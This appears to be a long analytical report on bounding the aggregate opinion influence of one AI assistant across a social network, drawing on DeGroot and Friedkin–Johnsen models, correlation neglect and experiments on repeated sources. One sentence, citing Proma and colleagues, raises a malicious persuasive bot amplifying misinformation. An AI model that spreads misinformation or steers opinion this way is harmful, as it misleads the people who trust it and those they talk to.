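# Bounding the aggregate influence of one AI assistant consulted across a social network

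## How one assistant reaches the same person twice

When many members of a social network (a circle of friends, a workplace, the users of a platform) consult the same AI assistant, it can change their opinions by two routes. Its answers may persuade them directly, and they may also pick up opinions from other members who got them from the assistant. The second route can reach people who have never used the assistant. The assistant's aggregate influence is the combined effect of both routes on everyone in the network. Bounding that influence means guaranteeing that it stays below a stated limit. Limiting the effect of one conversation on one user is not enough to guarantee this.

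Suppose a voter wants to know whether a rent cap would make housing in her city cheaper ten years from now. She asks an assistant, which says it probably would not. She then asks four friends. Three agree with the assistant and one disagrees. She does not know that the three who agree had asked the same assistant the week before.

The assistant's direct influence is the effect of its answer on the person who asked for it. Its relayed influence is the effect on that same person through friends who repeat the answer or who changed their minds because of it. The voter in this case receives both, and by her own count the tally is four to one.

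That count overstates her evidence. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, discuss a close parallel in which two friends both predict a thunderstorm, and the listener cannot tell whether they reached that view independently or heard the same radio forecast. If both heard the forecast, a listener who adds up their predictions counts it twice. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, proposes testing such cases by asking whether one should have expected the agreement in advance. If it was certain beforehand that twenty people would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one person's. Friends who copy the same assistant's answer come close to this case.

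Most friends do not simply copy the assistant, so only some of the independent information is lost. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The textbook formula for the variance of an average illustrates how much smaller. If n equally precise sources have errors that correlate with one another at ρ, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. If ρ were 0.5, an invented figure, for the assistant and the three friends who used it, the four would be equivalent to 1.6 independent sources, and the friend who disagrees would bring the total to 2.6. A hundred sources with that correlation would be equivalent to slightly less than two independent ones.

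*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that the stronger principle Alvin Goldman relied on, that dependent agreement adds nothing, is not true in general. The objection has force here, because a friend who works in housing finance and finds no fault in the assistant's answer gives the voter some evidence, since she could have found one. Pilditch and colleagues also describe cases in which dependent sources are more informative than independent ones. The three friends' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and how much weaker depends on what each of them did with the answer.

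The voter cannot easily work this out because she does not know who asked the assistant. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, studied a decision-maker who understands each source in isolation but does not know how the sources correlate. With two states of the world and two actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff relies on a single source and ignores the others. Few people guard against the worst case in this way. Pilditch and colleagues report that lay reasoners fail to appreciate how redundant sources become when they share evidence.

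### Opinions as numbers

To measure how far an assistant moves a population, we need to add up people's opinions, which usually means writing each one as a number. The number could be a probability, an estimate of a quantity or, as *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) suggests, a rating of how good Taylor Swift's music is. For the rent cap, the number is a person's confidence, from 0 to 100, that the cap would fail to make housing cheaper.

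Each entry W_ij of the influence matrix W is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, and each row sums to 1. People may reserve a share for their own current opinion. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) describes the weights as a finite resource that each person distributes, so more attention to one friend means less for the rest.

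The simplest rule for updating opinions goes back to the social psychologist John French in 1956 and, in general form, to the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974. In each round, everyone adopts the weighted average of the opinions they heard in the round before:

x_i(k+1) = Σ_j W_ij x_j(k)

Here x_i(k) is person i's opinion after k rounds. DeGroot averaging ends in consensus if chains of attention connect everyone to everyone and at least one person gives some weight to their own current opinion.

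Real groups often go on disagreeing. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, accounted for this by letting the conditions that formed people's opinions at the outset keep a weight in every later round. With a separate anchoring weight λ_i for each person, the Friedkin–Johnsen rule reads:

x_i(k+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j(k)

A person with λ_i = 1 never changes their opinion, and a person with λ_i = 0 follows the DeGroot model. Notation varies between papers. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) also puts the weight on the initial opinion but calls it θ. Proskurnikov and Tempo use λ for the opposite quantity, openness to others, which *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) writes as s.

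A network of three people shows the difference between the rules. The weights come from an example that Proskurnikov and Tempo take from French, and the opinions are invented. Persons 1 and 3 each give half their weight to their own opinion and half to person 2's, while person 2 gives a third to each of the three. Person 1 starts at 80 and the others at 50. Under DeGroot, person 2's opinion after one round is (80 + 50 + 50) / 3 = 60. Under Friedkin–Johnsen with every λ_i at one half, it is half of the initial 50 plus half of that 60, or 55.

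| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| DeGroot, round 1 | 65 | 60 | 50 |
| DeGroot, round 2 | 62.5 | 58.3 | 55 |
| DeGroot, long run | 58.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, round 1 | 72.5 | 55 | 50 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, round 2 | 71.9 | 54.6 | 51.3 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, long run | 71.5 | 54.6 | 51.5 |

Person 3 never speaks to person 1 and yet moves in round 2 under both rules, because person 2 has passed the opinion on.

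A person's position in the network also matters. Had person 2 started at 80 and the others at 50, DeGroot averaging would have taken everyone to 62.9 instead of 58.6. A person's centrality measures how much a change in their opinion moves everyone's. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate the centralities for this network under DeGroot as 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. Golub writes that "influence comes from being listened to", above all by people who are themselves influential, and one such listener can be enough. Anchoring makes centralities more equal. With every λ_i at one half, they are 4/13, 5/13 and 4/13, and as λ approaches 1, they approach equal shares.

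The assistant now needs a place in the rule. Let a be its answer, expressed on the same scale, and let β_i be the direct weight that person i gives to it:

x_i(k+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + β_i a + (1 − λ_i − β_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j(k)

This report adds the middle term, which is not in DeGroot's model or in Friedkin and Johnsen's. It has a precedent in another model that Proskurnikov and Tempo review, in which outside "communication sources" reach some people directly and others through a chain of acquaintances.

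In a numerical version of the voter example, she and her four friends all start at 50, and the assistant's answer amounts to 80. She puts a weight of 0.4 on her initial opinion, 0.2 on the answer and 0.1 on each friend. The three friends who asked the assistant weigh things in the same proportions. After one round, she and those three are at 56, and the fourth friend is still at 50. In the next round, her friends' average is 54.5, and she moves to 57.8. Of her 7.8-point shift, 6 points are direct influence and 1.8 are relayed through her friends. The assistant could therefore keep to a limit of 6 points in every conversation and still move the voter by more than 6.

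She still gave each friend a weight of 0.1, even though three of them were passing on the assistant's view. Fixed weights like these build in correlation neglect, which means treating reports that share a source as if they were independent.

### What a limit has to specify

We can't check the claim that "the assistant shifts opinion by at most five points" until we specify whose opinion is meant. In the DeGroot model, everyone ends with the same opinion, so the choice hardly matters in the long run. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, the three people in the table finish 20 points apart, and a limit on the shift in their average opinion would allow a large shift in one of them.

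The limit also has to specify which questions it covers. Someone may trust an assistant on tax law and ignore it on immigration, so β_i changes with the subject. A person's positions on different subjects can also depend on one another, and Proskurnikov and Tempo describe an extension of the Friedkin–Johnsen rule that models this. A shift in someone's view of rent caps could therefore change their view of planning rules that the assistant never mentioned.

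The measured influence also depends on the period covered. A survey after the first round would have found no shift in person 3's opinion. Under the DeGroot model, it would have found a shift of 5 points after the second round and 8.6 points in the long run.

An assistant's influence can be measured against what opinions would be if it gave another answer, or against what they would be if nobody had the assistant. The second difference is the presence effect, which depends on whether people would instead ask more friends, use a search engine, or keep the view they had. A small presence effect is no evidence that changing the answer would have a small effect. In a town where half the people hold opinions at 20 and half at 80, an assistant that always answers 50 would pull the two halves together. If both halves weigh the answer equally and have the same standing in the network, the average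 would stay at 50, so comparing average opinion with and without the assistant would show no difference. But if the developer changed the answer to 70, it would shift everyone's opinion.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured the effect of a bot's presence. Around the 2024 US presidential election, 1,265 participants rated political statements that were objectively true or false, read other people's responses, and could then revise their ratings. The control group saw three human responses. The treatment group saw two, plus a message from a language-model bot that had the correct answer and tailored its argument to the reader. On a five-point scale, ratings moved toward the truth by 0.35 with the bot and by 0.10 without it. (The paper's table of means has these two labels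 reversed, apparently by mistake.) The difference of 0.25 is the effect of having the bot in place of a third human. The experiment did not vary the bot's position, so it did not measure how far the same people would have moved had the bot argued the opposite.

Finally, a limit holds only for certain networks and patterns of use. If the assistant's users are mostly people like person 2, the same answers move the population further than if they are mostly people like person 1, so a limit may have to weight each user by position in the network. W may also change while the assistant is in use. Proma and colleagues let participants choose whom to follow after each round, and 70.2% of those in the treatment group followed the bot at least once. The humans they chose to follow also gave ratings closer to the truth, and so to the bot's, with an average distance of 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared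 with 2.02 in the control group. A limit calculated from last year's W would not cover a population that has since changed whom it listens to in response to the assistant.

### Influence and harm

The answer a enters these rules in the same way whether it corrects a common mistake or spreads one, and friends relay it in either case. The bot in the experiment gave accurate information, and beliefs became more accurate. Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious bot of similar design could plausibly amplify misinformation.

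An auditor can measure how far an assistant moves opinion on rent caps without first deciding what rent caps do, a question nobody can settle to everyone's satisfaction. This makes a limit easier to write, but the drawback is that the limit holds back good answers along with bad ones.

The net effect depends on what the population would believe without the assistant. Golub explains that under DeGroot averaging, the consensus approaches the truth as the crowd grows if people's initial opinions are independent and correct on average, and no individual's centrality stays large. Individual errors then cancel, but an error in the assistant's answer does not, because everyone who asked has the same one.

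In a hypothetical example, an assistant has a weight of 0.3 in the final average opinion of a large crowd whose own errors almost cancel out. If the assistant is wrong by 10 points, the crowd ends up wrong by about 3. If the crowd instead shares a misconception that makes it wrong by 15 points, and the assistant is right, the same weight cuts the crowd's error to 10.5. Limiting the weight to 0.1 would reduce the error in the first case from about 3 points to 1, but increase it in the second from 10.5 to 13.5.

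## A model of people who count one source several times

The weights of 0.3 and 0.1 in the last example were assumptions. A source's actual weight depends on how often people count it, and they can count it again whenever somebody passes it on. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, built a model of people who do not allow for repetition in what they hear. They call this failure persuasion bias. It is the form correlation neglect takes when people talk repeatedly over a network. In a working-paper version, Zwiebel, Vayanos and DeMarzo describe the effect as cumulative, so that hearing the same opinion again moves the listener again. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, later worked out the conditions under which a large crowd of such people still arrives at the truth.

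### How position comes to matter as well as accuracy

Everyone in the model begins with an initial opinion equal to the truth plus a random error that averages zero. People then hear their contacts' opinions and judge how precise each contact is. Precision means one divided by the variance of the error, so an accurate source has a high precision. If π_ij is the precision that person i assigns to person j, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best estimate after one round uses these weights, as Golub and Jackson explain:

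W_ij = π_ij / Σ_k π_ik

The first round of DeGroot averaging is therefore statistically sound, provided people judge one another's precision correctly. Problems start in the second round, because each contact's opinion then includes other people's information, and some of the listener's own, but everyone keeps using the same weights.

The three-person network from the previous section, in which persons 1 and 3 talk only to person 2, has the weights this formula gives when all three people are equally precise. After one round, person 2 holds the plain average of the three initial opinions, which is the best anyone can do. Person 1 should adopt that average, but she instead mixes it equally with her own current opinion, half of which came from person 2. She ends the second round with weights of 5/12 on her own initial opinion, 5/12 on person 2's and 2/12 on person 3's. In the long run, all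 three people settle on weights of 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7 instead of the correct 1/3 each.

Person 2 knows no more than the others and has more influence only because they have more contacts. DeMarzo and colleagues call this social influence. When attention is mutual and everyone divides it equally among their contacts, a person's share of influence is their number of contacts divided by the sum of everyone's contact counts. Golub and Jackson credit this formula to the 2003 paper. If each person counts as one of their own contacts, the three people have 2, 3 and 2 contacts, which gives the sevenths above.

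Accuracy still affects influence. Suppose person 1's initial opinion were four times as precise as each of the others', and everyone knew it. (Neither paper includes this variation or its arithmetic.) The correct weights would be 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, but repeated averaging produces 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07. Person 1 rightly gets the most influence, but person 2 gets three times as much as person 3 despite having information of the same quality.

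Golub and Jackson note that, by a theorem in the 2003 paper, a group of fixed size makes the best use of its information only if the weights meet a "knife-edge" restriction. Failing to meet it can do little harm, though. With three equally precise opinions of variance 1, the ideal average has a variance of 0.333 and the group's actual consensus has a variance of 0.347. Nobody in that network is much better connected than anyone else, but an assistant that everyone consults would be.

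### Why opinions on different issues line up

DeMarzo and colleagues also concluded that persuasion bias makes people's opinions on many separate issues converge to a single "left-right" spectrum. This happens because people discuss every issue over the same network. As they average each other's opinions, some patterns of disagreement shrink faster than others, and the slowest to shrink is the same for every issue.

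In the three-person network, the pattern of disagreement that fades most slowly has persons 1 and 3 on opposite sides and person 2 halfway between. It halves each round, while the only other pattern shrinks to a sixth of its size. On rent caps, the three started at 80, 50 and 50, and after two rounds they were at 62.5, 58.3 and 55. On school uniforms, an invented second issue, they start at 20, 80 and 60, so person 2 has the highest figure. After two rounds they are at 51.7, 57.8 and 61.7, with person 2 in the middle, as on rent caps. Anyone who knows how the three line up on rent caps can now guess that persons 1 and 3 will be at opposite ends on uniforms, although the two issues are unrelated.

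*An indirect test of the persuasion bias* (Page, 2020) checked this prediction against a large survey of political opinions in France just before a presidential election and found that opinions were far from one-dimensional. This is real evidence against the model, but mostly against its assumption that people give others' opinions the same weights on every subject and keep those weights long enough for the prediction to hold. A voter who trusts a colleague on housing but ignores him on schools violates that assumption without being any better at spotting repetition. Double counting also doesn't require the weights to last, because it can happen in a single round of conversation.

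### What an assistant does to the wisdom of a crowd

DeGroot averaging brings a growing crowd to the truth if people's initial errors are independent and average zero, and the most influential member's share of influence shrinks towards zero. Golub and Jackson call such a crowd "wise" and prove that the condition on influence is necessary as well as sufficient. If anyone keeps a fixed share, that person's error keeps a fixed weight in the consensus, and averaging over everyone else doesn't remove it.

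They also describe a common way for a crowd to fail to be wise. A group is "prominent" if everyone outside it gives it at least some minimum weight, directly or through intermediaries. If such a group stays small while the crowd grows, the crowd is not wise. In rough outline, they suppose that the prominent group starts out wrong and everyone else starts out right. After the group has spoken, everyone else has moved away from the truth by at least the minimum weight. Only the prominent group could lead the crowd all the way back, but if it had enough influence to do that, it also had enough to lead the crowd away in the first place.

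An assistant that everyone consults is a prominent group with one member. Not everyone has to use it directly, because attention through intermediaries counts. Golub and Jackson contrast their condition with one from a model of fully rational people, who go wrong only if a small group supplies all the information that a very large number of others have. In the model of naive averaging, some attention from everyone to a small group is enough for people to go wrong.

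The size of the effect depends on whether the assistant ever changes its answer. The following figures come from the updating rule with the assistant's term included, not from Golub and Jackson. Suppose the assistant's answer never changes, and people have no anchoring weight and each give the assistant a direct weight of 0.05. Every opinion then converges to the assistant's answer, however many people there are, and after 45 rounds the largest gap between an opinion and that answer is less than a tenth of its initial size. Anchoring prevents this. If everyone keeps a weight of 0.4 on an initial opinion and 0.2 on the answer, as the voter did, the assistant's share in the final opinions is 0.2 / (0.4 + 0.2), or a third, regardless of the number of people.

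An assistant that took on its users' average opinion would have less influence, but its share would not shrink as the population grew. If each person has eight friends, also consults the assistant and divides attention equally among the nine, the formula based on numbers of contacts gives the assistant a tenth of all influence. If only one person in ten consulted it, its share would be about 1.2%, which in a population of a million is still more than ten thousand times the average person's share.

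### One answer counted five times

Double counting is easiest to see with one person in one round. Suppose a voter's initial opinion is 0 with a precision of 1, and the assistant answers 1, also with a precision of 1. She then talks to four contacts who have no knowledge of their own and only repeat the assistant's answer of 1.

She has two pieces of information, which deserve equal weight. The correct estimate is 0.5, with a variance of 1/2. If she takes the assistant and the four contacts for five independent reports, she gets

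(0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 0.83

and believes that the variance is 1/6. So the repetition has shifted her estimate by another third of a point and made her three times as confident as she should be. Her real position is worse than that. She has put 5/6 of her weight on one source, which gives her estimate a true variance of (1/6)² + (5/6)² = 0.72, more than four times what she believes. Listening to her contacts has made her less accurate than she would have been had she stopped after asking the assistant.

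More contacts repeating the answer would move her further towards it. With nine she would reach 0.91, and with ninety-nine she would reach 0.99, where her own opinion would have almost no influence. The assistant would still be telling everyone the same thing, no more forcefully than before. The next section covers laboratory experiments on how closely people follow this pattern.

### When the contacts know something themselves

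Most people who have talked to the assistant also have information of their own, which a voter would lose by ignoring them to avoid counting the assistant several times. *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) uses a similar set-up to study political persuasion. One biased newspaper reaches every voter, each voter also has an independent private signal, and voters share this information on social media without allowing for the correlation in what they hear.

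In the revised example, each of the four contacts has a private opinion with a precision of 1, independent of everyone else's, and reports the average of that opinion and the assistant's answer. There are six independent pieces of information: the voter's, the assistant's and one from each contact. Each should get a sixth of the weight.

If the voter takes every report at face value, she gives each contact a precision of 2, since each has combined two equally good sources. Her own opinion and each contact's private opinion then get a tenth of the weight each, and the assistant gets half. If the assistant says 1 and all five people privately think 0, her estimate is 0.5, although the evidence supports 0.17. The table gives the true variance of her estimate, which is also its average squared error, under three ways of treating the contacts.

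| How the voter treats her contacts | Contacts only repeat the answer | Contacts add their own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects for the overlap | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Counts every report as independent | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Ignores the contacts | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the right-hand column, naive counting is much more accurate than ignoring the contacts, even though the voter gives the assistant three times the weight it deserves. Many people would therefore become less accurate if they followed advice to disregard friends who use the assistant, so a limit on the assistant's influence should not depend on that advice.

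The formula for the effective number of sources, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), applies here too. Half of each contact's report comes from the assistant, so the errors in the four reports correlate at 0.5, and the four are worth 1.6 independent reports. As n grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

That ceiling applies to someone who can only average the reports. The voter in this example has seen the assistant's answer herself. If she knows that each contact gave it half the weight, she can subtract it and recover all four private opinions. A shared source does much less damage to people who know what it said and how heavily others relied on it.

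### Would it help to ask different assistants?

If many people's opinions come from one assistant, spreading those people across several assistants could help, but how much depends on how often the assistants make the same mistakes. Five friends who each asked a different company's product are more like five independent witnesses if those products rarely make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to err together. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

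The 60% cannot be used as ρ in the formula, because two models that err independently will sometimes choose the same wrong answer by chance, about a third of the time if a question has three equally tempting wrong options. The figure also leaves out how often both models are wrong on the same question. In addition, a multiple-choice test has an answer key, which a forecast about rent caps lacks. The result makes full independence implausible for the models tested, and the finding about accurate models gives little reason to hope that better models' errors will be less alike. However, the result does not show how closely the newest assistants' errors agree on contested policy questions.

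If the errors of five different assistants had a correlation of 0.6, their answers would carry as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent answers. Even a hundred such assistants would be equivalent to fewer than 1.7. If all five answered 1 and the voter began at 0, her correct estimate would be 0.60. That is closer to the 0.5 she should reach with one assistant repeated five times than to the 0.83 that five independent sources would justify. Consulting different assistants therefore helps a little, but people who treat their answers as independent will be nearly as overconfident as people who count one assistant several times.

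It may even mislead them more. When four friends name different assistants, they seem to have checked one another's work, so the voter has less reason to be suspicious than if all four had named the same one.

### What a person would need to know to correct for the overlap

The best weights for overlapping reports are proportional to Σ⁻¹1, where Σ is the matrix of the variances and covariances of the reports' errors and 1 is a column of ones. For the voter's own opinion, the assistant's answer and four contacts, Σ has six variances and fifteen distinct covariances. She can't look these up, so she would have to work them out from who asked the assistant, what it told each of them, how much they relied on it, how much they already knew, and whom they had talked to since.

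*Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2019) gives an example of when a careful reader can correct for a shared source she never sees. The source informs many media outlets, and each outlet mixes the source's report with independent information of its own. The reader sees only the outlets. If all the outlets rely on the source equally, she cannot remove its error, however many of them she reads and however rational she is. She can remove it if some outlets have better information of their own and so rely on the source less.

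In an example with invented numbers, the assistant is the source. A large group of housing specialists gives the assistant's answer a weight of 0.2 and their own knowledge 0.8, while a large group of other people gives the answer and their own knowledge 0.5 each. The specialists' opinions average 46 and the others' average 55. Private errors cancel out within each group, so the 9-point gap must come from the groups' different reliance on the assistant. Their weights on its answer differ by 0.3, so the gap is 0.3 times the distance between that answer and the truth. That distance is therefore 30 points, which puts the assistant's answer at 70 and the truth at 40.

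The truth is lower than either group's average. A reader who averaged the two would get 50.5. To get the right result, she has to treat the second group's higher figure as a sign that the first group's is also too high, which amounts to giving the second group a negative weight. Few people would think of doing that with their friends' opinions. She also needs to know the weights of 0.2 and 0.5 to do the calculation.

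Dasaratha and colleagues extend this result to a fuller model, in which the facts keep changing and people learn from one another in a network. In this model, groups learn well if people have information of differing quality and understand how their contacts' opinions correlate. Without that understanding, even a group with the right mix of information does not learn well. Dasaratha and colleagues also find that giving everyone better information can badly hurt the group if it makes everyone's information alike. A good assistant that everybody uses might have this effect, although their model does not include an assistant.

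Rationality does not help when friends pass on only a verdict. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews models in which people see what others chose but not why. Once the earlier choices outweigh anything a person could know privately, a rational person follows them, and their choice then gives the next person no new information. An assistant can cause this immediately. Suppose it is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and each of 101 people, judging alone and independently, is right 60% of the time. Anyone who hears the assistant should side with it even when their own judgement differs, so all 101 will agree and be right 70% of the time. A majority vote on their private judgements would have been right about 98% of the time, but no listener can recover those judgements from 101 identical verdicts.

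Economists do not generally expect people to correct fully for counting one source several times. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, point out that doing so requires a reliable model of the world and complex conjectures about how everyone else behaves. They still regard the fully rational case as a useful benchmark. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume perfect rationality in real social networks because the inferences are so complex.

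The voter can at least ask her friends where they got their views. A friend can usually tell her whether he consulted the assistant himself, but he is much less likely to know whether the colleague who convinced him did.

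## Experiments on whether people discount a shared source

A voter who finds out which of her friends asked the assistant still has to decide how much to discount their agreement. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people can do this under much easier conditions, in which participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, knew exactly which reports overlapped and by how much.

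### When people know exactly what overlaps

Each participant estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for a closer estimate. Four computers, A to D, each made an equally reliable guess. One group saw the four guesses. The other saw A's guess and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D. The second group was in much the same position as a voter whose contacts each report the average of the assistant's answer and their own opinion. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's guess can work out B's from the average of the two. Participants had to calculate such averages correctly before they could begin.

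In one round the true number was 10, and the computers generated 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best estimate was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. The median estimate was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The second group's median was more than halfway from 7.75 to 9.88, the estimate a person would reach by ignoring the overlap.

Enke and Zimmermann measure the mistake with a number χ, defined by

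estimate = s̄ + (3/8) χ (s_A − s̄_BCD)

where s̄ is the average of all four guesses, s_A is A's guess, and s̄_BCD is the average of the other three. A person with χ = 0 corrects fully, and a person with χ = 1 treats the four numbers on the screen as independent. It follows from the formula that A's guess gets a weight of 1/4 + 3χ/8, so its share rises from 25% with full correction to 62.5% with none.

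The main comparison involved 188 people, half of whom played for triple stakes. Seeing averages instead of raw guesses raised mean χ by 0.38. Among those who saw averages, the median χ was 0.68 at normal stakes and 0.65 at triple stakes. Among those who saw raw guesses, the medians were 0.05 and 0.02. A χ of 0.68 gives A's guess about half of the total weight. At normal stakes the mistake cost people about €2.70 each, almost half of what they could expect to earn from their estimates.

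In their online appendix, Enke and Zimmermann use a statistical model to sort the 94 people who saw averages into types. With two types, 17% are close to fully correct, and the other 83% have an average χ of 0.79. With three types, the near-correct share is 14%. The model puts people in the near-correct group only if their errors were small from round to round, so someone who usually corrected but sometimes made a large error could be placed in another group. The 14% to 17% is therefore best read as the share who corrected consistently.

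Tripling the stakes made people spend longer on the task but did not reduce the bias. Showing them fewer messages did reduce it. With only two computers and one average, neglect disappeared, although participants in that version could get the right answer by copying the average. When people received the same two guesses as four messages, χ rose by 0.34, even though copying one of the messages would still have given the right answer.

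For people facing all four computers, the most useful change was to mix rounds of raw guesses with rounds of averages and tell participants to watch which kind they were in. The average χ fell by 0.25 and the median fell to 0.02, about the same as for people who saw only raw guesses. A hint to think carefully about what the averages meant worked about as well. Evidently, most people could do the arithmetic once they saw that there was something to correct. People did not learn this from experience alone. In a related experiment, participants traded assets using overlapping reports and learned the true value after each round, but they improved little, if at all.

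The size of the bias varied between versions of the task, so a population model should not assume a fixed value of 0.68. In a rerun that let participants start whenever they had finished reading the instructions, the median χ was 0.24. In another, where participants also learned in advance which numbers were likely, it was 0.39.

### When the overlap builds up through a network

People in a real network aren't shown who relied on whom. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, tested what happens when people know only roughly how connected everyone is. They recruited 1,040 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and arranged them in sequences of 40. Each person guessed which of two equally likely states was true, using a private clue and the guesses of some of the people before them. Someone using only the clue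 would be right 69% of the time.

Dasaratha and He ran 130 sparse networks, in which each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given earlier guess, and 130 dense networks, in which the chance was 75%. They looked at the last eight people in each network, who had the most earlier guesses to draw on. Seeing others' guesses raised these people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points in the sparse networks but only 4.1 in the dense ones (p = 0.024).

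This is hard to explain if people correct for overlap. Dasaratha and He calculate that a fully rational person in 33rd place would be right at least 96.8% of the time in a dense network, so a sparse one could do only slightly better. The last eight people were actually right about 73% of the time. Correlation neglect explains the result more easily. The first few guesses influence many of the later ones, so someone who counts them all as independent gives the first few far too much weight, and this happens more often in denser networks.

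A second version of the experiment supports that explanation. The first 32 people saw only their own clues, so their guesses were independent, and the last eight saw some of those guesses. This time the denser networks did better, with 72.5% of guesses correct against 68.2% in the sparser ones. More connections helped when the people being observed had not influenced one another.

Both figures are surprisingly low. Someone in the dense version saw about 24 independent guesses on average, and the majority of 24 such guesses would be right about 97% of the time. People apparently gave other people's judgement much less weight than it deserved, which is a common finding in experiments of this kind, according to Dasaratha and He. For estimates of relayed influence, this means that correlation neglect raises the assistant's share of the weight a person gives to her contacts, but that weight may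 be small to begin with.

In a field experiment, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) compared DeGroot averaging with fully rational (Bayesian) learning in Indian villages and among Mexican students. Dasaratha and He report that the participants interacted repeatedly with the same neighbours and failed to account for redundant information. Dasaratha and He also describe an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which many participants responded sensibly when everyone could see all earlier participants. In a more complicated network, the naive model fitted more of their choices than the rational one. Few gave anyone's opinion a negative weight, which correct reasoning sometimes requires. Richardson and colleagues (2025) suggest that an everyday understanding of conformity can make people watch for this kind of cascade, but they describe the evidence that people do so as mixed.

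### Four articles that cite one expert

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 American adults invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four articles that said it would, each citing a different expert, and one that said it would not. A second group read the same mix, but all four positive articles cited the same expert. A third group, the baseline, read one article on each side. Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve, from 0 to 100.

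Citing four different experts raised agreement by 15 points over the baseline (0.74 standard deviations), and citing one expert four times raised it by 13 points (0.61 standard deviations). The 2-point difference was not statistically significant. Participants were good at picking out the experts' names afterwards, and the pattern held even among those who identified every source correctly.

Yousif and colleagues repeated the comparison four times, each time with 240 new participants. The table gives the rise in agreement over the baseline, in points.

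| What people read | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, with a question about the sources before the rating | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, only people who had called different sources more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

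The student essays all drew on the same six facts, so people who read four of them learned no more than they would have from one. Students also lack the expertise to check an economic claim, so it is harder to argue that each essay was a further check on the facts.

Asking people to recall the sources before they gave their rating seemed at first to make little difference. But when Yousif and colleagues excluded the highest and lowest fifth of ratings in each group, the repeated expert was less persuasive than four different ones, and a preregistered repeat gave the same result. So some people may partly discount a shared source once a question has drawn their attention to it.

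In the fourth experiment, half of the participants said beforehand that articles citing different sources would be more believable than articles citing the same one. Among those people, the 6-point gap in the table was again not significant. However, each group included only about 40 of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate discount. The result does show that people who endorse the principle may still find one expert cited four times much more convincing than one expert cited once.

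The clear exception is the question of whether there was a bear on campus. When four articles relied on one student's claim about it, readers gave the repetition almost no weight, apparently because they understood that only one person had looked. A forecast about rent caps is much more like the forecast about Japan's economy, because nobody can observe the answer and a friend who repeats the assistant's view might have thought it through first.

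### When a shared source deserves extra trust

That possibility makes it hard to say how much of the 13 points was a mistake. If several journalists independently choose to rely on one expert, their choice is evidence that she is reliable. Suppose half of all experts are reliable, and each journalist who interviews an unreliable expert notices and drops her half the time. If all four journalists cite an expert, the probability that she is reliable rises from 50% to 94%. These numbers are invented, but any real screening would also raise the probability. Enke and Zimmermann's computers could not choose their sources, so this explanation can't apply to their experiment.

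*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which participants who repeatedly saw the same source often judged it especially credible because so many others had cited it.

The argument is weaker for an assistant. People usually choose one before they know how it will answer a question about rent caps, and some use whichever one came with their phone. Four friends' choice of the same assistant may be evidence about its general record, but it is little evidence that this answer is right. A friend who checked the answer adds evidence, as would one who tried several assistants and kept the most reliable.

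Connor Desai and colleagues also tested whether repetition eventually stops persuading people. Participants saw invented social media posts about genetically modified crops, first one in favour and one against, then three rounds of three posts that all took the same side. For some people every post cited a different expert, and for others every post cited the same one. The posts in those three rounds were in favour of the crops in the first experiment (132 people analysed) and against them in the second (146 people).

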